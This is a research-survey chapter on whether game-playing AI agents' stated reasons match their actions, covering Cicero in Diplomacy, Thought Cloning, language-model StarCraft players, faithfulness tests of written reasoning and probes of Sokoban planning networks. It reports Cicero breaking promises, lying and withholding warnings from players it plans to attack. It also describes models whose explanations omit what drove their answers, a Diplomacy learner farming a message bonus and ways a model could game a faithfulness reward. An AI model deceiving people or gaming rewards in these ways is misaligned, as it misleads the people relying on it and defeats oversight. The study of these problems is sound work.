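Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, chooses its own plans and talks to people about them. In the game, seven players move armies and fleets around a map to control territories. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's, but no promise is binding. In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league and scored more than twice its human opponents' average.

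*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes how Cicero connects its messages to its moves. A planning program picks an "intent", a set of planned actions for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. A language model then writes a message to match, based on the intent, the conversation and the state of the board.

The language model learned this from 12.9 million messages in human games. The messages didn't record the plans behind them, and players' eventual moves were a poor substitute because a player might have lied or changed plans later in the conversation. The researchers therefore trained another model to infer the plans, using exchanges that a lie detector had classified as truthful and showing the model each conversation only up to the message in question. In a small test, the inferred plans matched the messages 97% of the time, compared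 with 77% for a simpler method. The language model thus learned roughly what an honest player with a given plan would write.

Experts then rated messages for 126 game situations, before any filtering:

| What the language model received | Consistent with the game state | Consistent with Cicero's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% |
| Also the game state | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| Also the intent | 87.3% | 92.9% |

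Even when Cicero was given the intent, about one message in 14 did not fit the plan. One of its filters looks for such contradictions. In a test it caught 65% of them, and it removed 24% of all messages.

Another filter removes messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, such as a warning to a player it is about to attack. So a message may fit Cicero's plan but omit the part that matters most to the player reading it.

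### How Cicero can break its word

A message that was true when Cicero sent it can become false before the turn ends. Cicero recalculates its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and acts on the latest version. In one example, Cicero controls France and offers England a truce, which fits its plan at the time. If England agrees, Cicero plans to withdraw its fleet, but a hostile reply changes the plan to attacking Edinburgh with that fleet.

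Cicero's earlier promises have only a weak influence on its final move. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a),$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected value of the action given what the other players will probably do, and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human player would take it after the same conversation. The weight $\lambda$ is only 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised to support a neighbour, and people who made that promise would keep it with a probability of 0.90 and attack with a probability of 0.01. The second term then favours keeping the promise by $0.003 \times \ln 90 \approx 0.0135$. If an attack raises the expected value by more than that, Cicero attacks.

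The planner also covers only the current turn. A model that imitates human players supplies the intended moves for later turns, so Cicero may have no plan of its own when it promises something for next year.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to, but acknowledge that its messages occasionally contradicted its plans. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this description and reports many cases in which Cicero broke deals or told outright lies. Some of these cases come from a game that Cicero won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In one case, Cicero played France, conspired with Germany to trick England, and made a commitment that, according to *AI Deception*, it never intended to keep.

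The broken promises are real, but messages and moves alone cannot establish what Cicero intended when it made them. For that, an investigator would need the plan it held when it sent the message:

| Plan when Cicero promised support | Final move | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Support | It kept its promise |
| Support | Attack | It changed its plan after a sincere promise |
| Attack | Attack | The promise was false from the start |

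Only the last row would be a commitment that Cicero never intended to keep, and even that might happen because the language model failed to follow the intent. A player attacked by an ally could not tell the last two rows apart.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) similarly distinguishes broken commitments from lies. It converts messages into a structured list of the actions a speaker promises, then compares these with the speaker's orders at the start and end of the turn. Human players in its games also marked which of their own messages were deceptive. The paper acknowledges that it cannot capture all deception, because deception depends on a player's internal state. For Cicero, saving the intents makes part of that state available.

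The intents still don't give reasons for the moves they list, such as sending a fleet to the North Sea. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions. Cicero sometimes gave explanations anyway, and *AI Deception* recounts one that it gave after breaking an agreement by attacking Russia. The intent can constrain which moves such a message mentions, but the language model has to supply the motive from what it learned about how people talk in Diplomacy, much as the Frogger explainer did.

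### Writing a thought before each action

Cicero's plans never include a purpose, but researchers can include purposes in an agent's training data. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) train an agent to write a short thought at every step and then act on it, similar to the step-by-step reasoning of language models. They use the hardest level of BabyAI, a simple grid world. The agent must carry out missions such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key" in a maze of nine rooms, and it sees only the seven-by-seven area in front of it.

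The agent has two parts. The first writes a thought $th_t$ based on the mission, the agent's observations so far and its earlier thoughts. The second chooses an action $a_t$ based on the mission, the observations and the current thought. Both learn by imitating examples in which every action comes with a thought. Training minimises

$$\sum_t \Big[-\alpha \log P(th_t \mid \text{mission}, o_{1:t}, th_{1:t-1}) \;-\; \log P(a_t \mid \text{mission}, o_{1:t}, th_t)\Big],$$

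where $o_{1:t}$ are the observations and $\alpha$, set to 2, is the weight on getting the thought right.

Hu and Clune hope to train such agents on online videos of people talking while they play. For this experiment, they instead used a hand-written program that solves BabyAI levels by making explicit plans, and translated its current plan into a sentence with fixed rules. This gave them a million example runs. Apart from some noise they added on purpose, each sentence states what the program was really doing, whereas remarks by human players may not accurately describe what the players are doing.

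| Training | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| Thoughts and actions | 96.2% |
| Actions only | 91.2% |
| Actions only, with a network of similar size and twice as many examples | 92.7% |

Thoughts therefore helped the agent learn, but this doesn't show that a given thought caused a given action. The second part of the agent also receives the mission and observations of the surroundings as input, so it could choose the right action without using the thought.

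Hu and Clune measured how often the agent announced an action in its thoughts before taking it, excluding actions that only move the agent. The score was almost perfect, even on missions much harder than those in training. This resembles correlational faithfulness, since the thoughts match the actions when nobody interferes.

The researchers also replaced the agent's thoughts with those of the hand-written program, and its success rate rose to nearly 100% even on the hardest missions. Because only the thoughts had changed, this is causal evidence that they affect the agent's actions. But all the new thoughts were good advice, and the agent could also see the mission. Giving it thoughts that contradicted the mission would show more clearly which of the two it follows.

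An early version of Hu and Clune's agent had always received correct thoughts during training and had never practised recovering from a wrong one. In one test, it began to think "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" at step 53 and kept trying to act on this mistaken thought until time ran out at step 2,880. Because Hu and Clune could read the agent's thoughts, they identified the problem and fixed it by gradually replacing the correct thoughts with the agent's own during training.

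Hu and Clune also used the agent's readable thoughts to stop it before it did something forbidden. They banned touching red objects, picking up balls, or picking up the object the mission asked for, and halted the agent whenever it stated in its thoughts that it was about to take a banned action. This prevented almost every violation. The method works only while the agent states what it is about to do, and training on human speech could make it do so less reliably. Hu and Clune warn that an agent trained this way might pick up people's false but persuasive rationalisations.

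Some of the thoughts state a purpose as well as an action, which Cicero's intents do not. The agent may think "open red door to explore", or it may open the same door to complete a mission that asks for an open door. The announcement score checks only the action. To test the purpose, an investigator could change it in the thought and keep the action the same. An agent that opens the door to explore should then go through and look around, while one that opens it to complete the mission should turn to its next task. If the agent did the same thing in both cases, the words "to explore" would have no effect on its behavior, like an ordinary decoder's message.

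## Game players built on language models and the reasoning they write

Hu and Clune's agent learned to write its thoughts from a million example runs. A large language model doesn't need special training for this, because it has already learned from human text how people explain their actions. If a program describes a game to it, the model can analyse the position, choose an action and give a purpose for it. A player built this way makes its choice in the same text as its reasons, whereas Cicero relied on a separate planner to pick its moves.

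### From the game to text and back

Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, built TextStarCraft II, which lets language models play full matches through text. Their player works in five steps:

1. A program lists the player's resources, units, buildings, work in progress and research, along with any visible enemies.
2. Fixed rules shorten each list, and the program collects several of them before it calls the language model.
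3. The model writes an overview of the situation, an analysis of the enemy's strategy, a plan and a list of decisions.
4. Another program finds the decisions in this text, matches them to permitted commands and puts them in a queue.
5. Scripts carry out the commands and choose the exact positions and targets.

Five minutes into one match, the model wrote that its opponent had a Roach Warren and a Spawning Pool, which suggested an army of Roaches and an early attack. It wrote that it should therefore prioritise defensive structures, and selected a Photon Cannon and a Shield Battery to build.

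The model writes its analysis before its decisions, and each new word depends on the words before it, so the analysis can affect the decisions. The separate explainer for Frogger did not influence the moves it described. But the model, like Hu and Clune's agent, also receives information about the game while it decides, so it might have built the same defences without the analysis.

The text also leaves out part of what the player does. If this system had built AlphaStar's wall, a script would have placed the depots, and the model's text could not explain the gap. The model also makes several decisions at once, which wait in a queue, so attackers may already be inside the base when the last one takes effect. Its stated purpose could then be correct even though the timing makes it look wrong.

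### The evidence from StarCraft II

Ma and colleagues argue that their player is easier to interpret than AlphaStar and makes more rational strategic choices. As evidence, they compare a match in which AlphaStar failed to prepare for an attack by flying units called Oracles with one in which the language model built defences in advance. They also cite excerpts from the model's log, such as the one about Roaches.

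A few selected moments can't establish that the reasons in the log produced the actions. Two other experiments are more informative. In one, GPT-3.5 played with either a simple prompt or a detailed one that led it through an overview, an analysis, a plan and a decision.

| Difficulty of built-in opponent | Wins with simple prompt | Wins with detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 25% | 100% |
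| Level 4 | 12.5% | 84% |
| Level 5 | 0% | 50% |
| Level 6 | 0% | 8.3% |

Writing more reasoning probably helped the model play, although the detailed prompt may also have helped by reminding it what to consider.

The other experiment suggests the opposite. Ma and colleagues trained smaller models on the inputs and actions from GPT-3.5's games, with the reasoning removed. The best of these models won 9 of 20 games against the level 5 opponent, compared with 11 of 20 for GPT-3.5 with its reasoning. The two-game difference could easily be chance. The smaller models played with less variety, mostly by mass-producing a unit called the stalker, but their results show that a model can play about this well without writing any reasons. GPT-3.5's reasons may still have influenced its own moves.

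The link between text and action is more complicated in later systems. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) describes EpicStar, a player with a memory of 4,592 moments from five games won by a rule-based program. At each step, EpicStar looks up the most similar moments from the same time in those games and copies the action from the best match. The language model proposes actions only at intervals, and EpicStar uses them when the memory doesn't supply one.

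With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, EpicStar won 67.5% of its games at level 5. When Wu and Hu switched off the model's proposals, it still won 60%. At level 6, where the opponent is stronger, it won 30% with the proposals and 17.5% without them. Most of the success at level 5 therefore came from actions copied from the rule-based program, and the faithful explanation for those actions is that EpicStar did what the program did.

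EpicStar also asks the language model to describe the strategy behind the moments it retrieves. This description is a guess about another player, much like the guesses language models wrote about the rescue agents. It can influence the actions the model then proposes, but it doesn't explain the copied actions.

### Predicting the result before acting

*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes StarWM-Agent, in which a language model first proposes an action. A second model, trained on recorded games, predicts what the player would see five seconds after taking that action. The first model then receives the prediction as input and either keeps or changes its proposal.

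In one example, the model proposed building a supply depot. The predicted result was that the player's minerals would fall to 50, the depot would be 23% complete, and there would still be room for 18 more units. The model then decided to train a worker instead. The record contains the proposed action, its expected result and the revised decision, which is close to the explicit comparison that makes a planner's reasons readable.

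The explanation is still incomplete, because the system predicted the result of building the depot but not of training the worker. The prediction may explain why the model dropped the depot, but not why it chose a worker over every other option. The model might also have changed its choice because it was asked twice. An investigator could check by replacing the prediction with a false one in which minerals remain plentiful. If the model still dropped the depot, a shortage of minerals was not the reason.

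The predictions were good for the player's own economy but not for the enemy. On a measure where 0 is perfect, the error for minerals was 0.19, compared with 0.49 for assuming that nothing would change. For the enemy's layout, the prediction did slightly worse than that assumption, with an error of 18.09 compared with 16.13. A purpose such as keeping attackers out depends on what the enemy does next, so it would be based on the least reliable part of the prediction.

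Even so, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that adding predictions raised the win rate by 30%, 15% and 30% against three levels of built-in opponent. This is evidence that the predictions are useful overall, but it doesn't show that each change of mind happened for the reason the record suggests.

### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (November 2025) presents an agent that plays in three-dimensional virtual worlds. The agent is built on the company's Gemini language models, and the company calls it an "interactive gaming companion". Part of its appeal is that it can tell the human player what it intends to do.

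Some of the public evidence for SIMA 2's reasoning comes from demonstrations. According to eWeek's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 Brings Gemini Into 3D Games*, researchers showed reporters a series of controlled tests. In one, the agent entered the space game No Man's Sky, surveyed a rocky landscape, spotted a distress beacon and moved towards it.

If SIMA 2 outputs a message that it is going to the beacon and then goes there, the match between its words and actions is useful to a human partner. But the agent might head for any bright or unusual object and call this one a beacon because that is the sensible description. The CoinRun agent also appeared to be pursuing the coin until Langosco and colleagues moved it. A more informative demonstration would place a different bright object nearby, or move the beacon after SIMA 2's message.

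### Changing the question

Researchers have tested written reasoning more systematically, mostly in question answering rather than games. One approach is to edit the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the edit.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 compares two candidates for a nursing job. The model preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, personality and skills, but never gender.

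To measure this, they use a language model to identify the concepts in a question, such as gender or age, and to write versions in which one concept is different or missing. The effect of a concept $C$ is the average change in the model's answers:

$$CE(x,C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x_i)\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original question, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the changed versions, and $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer. They then calculate how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two quantities across all the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to mention the concepts that matter least.

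| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals. They are wide because each set had only 30 questions, and they overlap so much that the models' ranking is uncertain. All three models are several generations old.

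One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asked who was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, saying the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, the situation was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 on its answers, yet none of its explanations mentioned it. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgements that involve social identity.

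A model can score well even when its explanations rarely mention an important factor. On the same question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because its explanations usually mentioned what the men were doing, which had the largest effect. Only 2% of them mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether a model's reasoning mentions a cue that influenced its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this test counts only cases where the cue changed the answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score by mentioning every cue, including those that made no difference. The correlation avoids this problem because it also includes concepts that had no effect.

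### Changing the reasoning

The opposite approach is to keep the question fixed, change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes with it. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, replaced a model's reasoning with text from another model. They first had a language model remove any explicit statement of the answer from that text, so that the model being tested couldn't just copy it.

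On medical calculations, giving models the same reasoning raised their agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, though they sometimes agreed on wrong answers. Replacing GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning with that of a much smaller model lowered its accuracy from 43% to 24%.

This test gives good evidence that reasoning can steer a model, but it doesn't establish why the model that wrote the reasoning gave its answer. That model might have settled on an answer early and then written a justification that happens to lead other models to the same answer. The test also replaces all the reasoning at once, so it can't identify which sentence mattered.

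Training can make reasoning more persuasive without making it more accurate. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a small model better at the same calculations. When other models received its reasoning, their agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%.

Both approaches can be used beyond questions and answers. In the StarCraft match, an investigator could remove the Roach Warren from the description of the game and see whether the model still built defences, or leave it in and rewrite the model's analysis so that the enemy seemed to be concentrating on its economy. If the model still built defences after this rewrite, its original analysis was probably not needed for that decision.

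### Rewarding faithful explanations

Cheah and colleagues train models directly to mention what influenced their answers, rather than only testing their explanations. Their experiments use reading and common-sense questions, not games.

In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the answer changes to Jordan wanting to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if adding the word changes the answer, as it does here, and not otherwise.

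Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions it and 0 otherwise. The model receives a reward of 1 when $M=I$ and 0 when they differ. The overall score is the correlation between $I$ and $M$ across many questions:

$$\phi=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Here $TP$ counts insertions that changed the answer and were mentioned, $FN$ those that changed it but were not mentioned, $FP$ those that were mentioned but didn't change it, and $TN$ those that neither changed it nor were mentioned. As an invented example, suppose 100 insertions changed the answer and 100 didn't. If 83 of the first group and 17 of the second were mentioned, the model's score would be $(83\times83-17\times17)/10{,}000=0.66$.

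The untrained models scored close to zero. After training, the scores on new questions were:

| Insertion | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Hint about what somebody believes | 0.664 | 0.607 |

Scores reached 0.691 on kinds of questions not included in training. However, the paper reports the same three figures (0.664, 0.607 and 0.691) for a different experiment, in which models learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one set may be a copying error.

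Training on one kind of insertion did little to help the models with the other. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words, but training on hints didn't help it with random words. Qwen showed no similar transfer in either direction.

### How a model could earn the reward

Cheah and colleagues designed the score so that simple tricks would fail. Half the insertions in their data changed the answer, so mentioning all or none of them gives a correlation of zero. They also checked whether the models copied long passages of the question in order to include the inserted word, and found no sign of this. The models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. This reduces the risk of an unwanted mention but also gives the reader less information.

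Other problems are harder to rule out. A program detects mentions by looking for forms of the inserted word, so it would count an explanation saying that the word "secretly" made no difference, even though that explanation denies the influence it is supposed to disclose.

A model might also learn which words usually change people's answers. "Secretly" makes an act of kindness look suspicious, and most readers could guess its effect without knowing anything about the model. Explanations based on such guesses would often be correct but would fail when the model had an unusual reason. Researchers could check this by asking a different model to predict which insertions matter. If it did equally well, the trained model could have succeeded without special access to its own decisions.

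The training labels record which insertions changed the original model's answers, but training may have changed how the model answers. The researchers acknowledge that its decisions may have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise the score without improving disclosure. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original's. If they use the original's, they partly measure how well the trained model describes how it decided before training.

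Even a perfect score would not fully establish AlphaStar's motive. AlphaStar would earn the reward for reporting "I raised the depots because attackers appeared" whether it raised them out of habit or as part of a plan to keep the attackers out. To distinguish the two, the training would also have to vary whether the depots could block the attackers, and reward AlphaStar for correctly reporting whether that affected its choice.

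### What changed as a model learned Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study how a language model's writing changes as it learns a game. They trained a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to play Diplomacy, rewarding it mainly for gaining territory, with a small bonus for sending messages. Two training runs produced 6,400 records of play, including the model's private reasoning and diary entries. The main analysis used 900 records from the run in which the model improved.

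The researchers looked for changes in two ways. In the first, another language model, Gemma 3, processed the records, and a sparse autoencoder broke Gemma 3's internal activity into about 262,000 features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts such as references to Napoleon. They calculated which features became more or less common in the player's writing as training progressed. A language model then described these features, discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest into hypotheses, for example that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona.

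In the second, language models summarised each game, combined the summaries for each stage of training and proposed hypotheses about what had changed. Both methods analyse what the player wrote, not the internal activity that produced its moves.

Three developers of the training environment judged whether the hypotheses were helpful. In a later, more demanding test, language models and people read two short excerpts and decided which came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them.

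| Source of hypotheses | Experts' rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) | Significantly helped language models | Improved people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |

People chose correctly about 48% of the time without a hypothesis, which is no better than guessing. Knowing that the player increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area" raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, and knowing about the imperial persona raised it by 35. But 10 of the 18 hypotheses made people less accurate. The hypothesis that the player had less trouble submitting its orders as training went on lowered accuracy the most, by 48 points.

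These individual figures are rough because 32 participants gave only 277 answers. The excerpts were also short, which is a disadvantage for patterns that develop over a whole game. Still, the experts rated the summaries highest, and the summaries did worst in both practical tests, so a hypothesis that sounds helpful to someone who knows the system well can still mislead people who try to use it.

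One of the hypotheses from the summaries was that the player increasingly proposed peace to hide plans for an attack. The hypothesis lowered people's accuracy by 23 points, and a similar one did not significantly help the language models ($p=0.65$). The study therefore provides little evidence that training made the player more deceptive. However, the test could easily have missed such a change, because a short excerpt seldom contains both the peace proposal and the attack.

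Yan and colleagues also gave ten of the feature-based hypotheses to an untrained model as instructions. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report $p=0.006$, but with the ten games per condition they describe, the spreads they give would produce a p-value of about 0.05. The improvement is promising but less certain than their p-value implies. The result also doesn't show which of the ten behaviours helped.

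The features helped find problems in training. They distinguished the successful run from the failed one three batches before the scores did, mainly because only the successful player had learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game.

They also showed that the successful player had started sending duplicate messages. It earned 0.02 points per message during part of each turn, so the bonus probably explains the duplicates. But the player also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues suggest that the habit had spread from a rewarded action to a similar one. If asked about the entries, the player could easily have said that it wanted to keep a careful record, and nothing in its training would have rewarded a more accurate answer.

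## Finding goals and plans inside the network

An agent's written reasons can be false, and AlphaStar doesn't write any. Researchers who have the trained network, and not just its replays, can instead examine the internal activity that leads to an action. This activity consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers. Researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from those numbers.

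### What a probe computes

A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. It multiplies the network's activity $g$ by these weights and adds up the results, which gives the answer a score:

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g.$$

A probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of numbers from the network, and its reading is the answer with the highest score. Suppose a probe uses two numbers in AlphaStar's memory to predict whether attackers will get into the base, with weights $(2,-1)$ for "they get in" and $(-1,1)$ for "they stay out". If the two numbers are $(2,1)$, the scores are 3 and −1, so the probe's reading is "they get in". To find the weights, an investigator records the activity at many moments, labels each moment with what happened next, and adjusts the probe's weights, without changing AlphaStar, until the readings fit the labels.

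Accurate readings alone don't show that AlphaStar has learned to make this forecast. The probe may be computing the answer itself, for example from a gap in the wall visible on the screen. Investigators can check this by training another probe on the raw game input. They can also train one on a network with the same design but random weights, because even an untrained network mixes information from different parts of the screen, and a probe may use that mixture. If either control probe is as accurate as the original, the readings aren't evidence of anything AlphaStar learned.

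A probe that beats both controls shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. A decoder whose message no part of the agent reads has the same weakness. The investigator therefore has to change the activity and watch what the agent does. The simplest edit adds an answer's weights to the activity:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

This raises the answer's score by $w_k^{\top} w_k$. In the example, adding $(-1,1)$ changes the activity to $(1,2)$ and the scores to 0 and 1, so the reading changes to the attackers staying out. If AlphaStar then left its depots down, the edited activity must have influenced the decision.

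### A plan in Sokoban

The most thorough work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays the game well. Its network runs through its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. The network's activity has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer.

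The researchers guessed that an agent that plans would represent, for every square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The possible values for each are up, down, left, right and never. They trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore scored each answer separately with $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$ and averaged the five scores. For "left", $P$ is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of true "left" squares that the probe labels "left".

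| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Game input, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Final layer, three-by-three patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Game input, three-by-three patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Probes trained on the network's activity score much higher than probes trained on the game input, but the game input is a weak baseline. A single square of the board contains almost no information about where the agent will go, whereas the network's activity at that square combines information from its surroundings, as it would even in an untrained network. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on snapshots of the agent from the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, and the scores rose mainly at the start of training. This is close to a control with an untrained network, but not an exact one, because the agent moves differently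 early in training, so the probe has different moves to predict.

The probes also ruled out the idea that the agent stores a list of its next moves. Probes that predicted its action one to ten steps ahead from the network's activity did only a little better than probes that used the game input. The plan seems to specify routes but not when the agent will take them.

Drawing the readings as arrows on the board shows the plan forming. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it could move, the readings got steadily better at predicting its later moves.

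In another set of levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor with another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed to stand still for three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this difference if the agent has to extend a route back from the far end before it can detect the problem.

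### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction to the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar size.

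| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, but their results varied widely from one set of numbers to another, so some disturbances on the short route are apparently enough to send the agent the other way. Edits using the probe's weights worked much more often, and readings taken afterward showed a new plan along the long route. When the researchers left out the "never" part, success fell, especially for the agent's own path. The agent seems to choose its path largely by avoiding squares that it doesn't expect to use.

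Other edits improved the agent's play. The agent solved none of another 200 levels with blocked corridors unless it had extra time. Adding the weights for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve some of them immediately.

All these levels were hand-made. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent on difficult standard levels. Their edit makes the smallest change to the activity $h$ that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

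$$h' = h + \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - w^{\top}h).$$

| What the probe reads | $F_1$ | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts a success if any of the three other directions works without getting a box stuck. The probe for the next box was more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but editing the network's activity using either probe rarely affected play. An investigator who stopped at decoding could have reported that the agent moved "because it was going for that box", even though the decoded activity hardly influences the move.

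The agent's direction is puzzling because Bush and colleagues could change its path almost every time. They edited the whole short route at every step, in levels with two clear alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and the rest of the network still contained the old plan. When they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

### Walking in circles

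The same agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Using probes, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. They concluded that the agent delays moves it can't undo until it has a better plan.

They then trained the agent with a small bonus for standing still. It delayed for about as many steps as before, but spent more of them standing and fewer walking. Walking in circles was therefore probably a way to gain time, since the agent did less of it when another way to delay earned more reward. This is strong evidence about why training produced the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network represents a need for more time. Training can favour a useful delay even if the agent doesn't represent its benefit.

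### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the mechanism that produces the plan. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected the channels and found that 59 store routes. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right.

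One test of these labels involved erasing what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recalculate the channels from the current image. Doing this to the 59 route channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random set of 37 route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

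The network builds a route in four steps:

1. It puts high values next to boxes and targets.
2. Its connections copy these values one square further at every round, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker connections allow a route to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon wipes out the weaker.

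When the researchers cut the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active. When they strengthened the copying connections by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Four other networks they trained separately had the same kinds of connections.

The 2024 paper found no sign that the agent compares several plans and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't. The later work partly overturns that conclusion, because the competition between routes is a simple form of comparison.

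Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's action more often than using probes did. Editing the box channels changed it in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the older probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan. The rate was highest, at 99.7%, for channels that store only the agent's next action. Those channels sit just before the output, so changing them is bound to change the move, but it doesn't show what the move is for.

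Knowing how the network chooses a route can correct a plausible account of the agent's motive. The agent takes whichever route connects to the target first. The values in the channels don't depend on a route's length, but the shorter route usually connects first because it needs fewer rounds of copying. Someone who sees the agent take it would say that the agent wanted to save steps, since each step lowers its score. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A faithful explanation is therefore that the agent took the route that connected first, while saving steps only describes the usual result.

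### Where the cheese is

Researchers found routes represented in the Sokoban network, and in a maze-solving network they found the location of an object that the agent often heads for. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' examples of goal misgeneralisation, a maze agent trained with cheese only in the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

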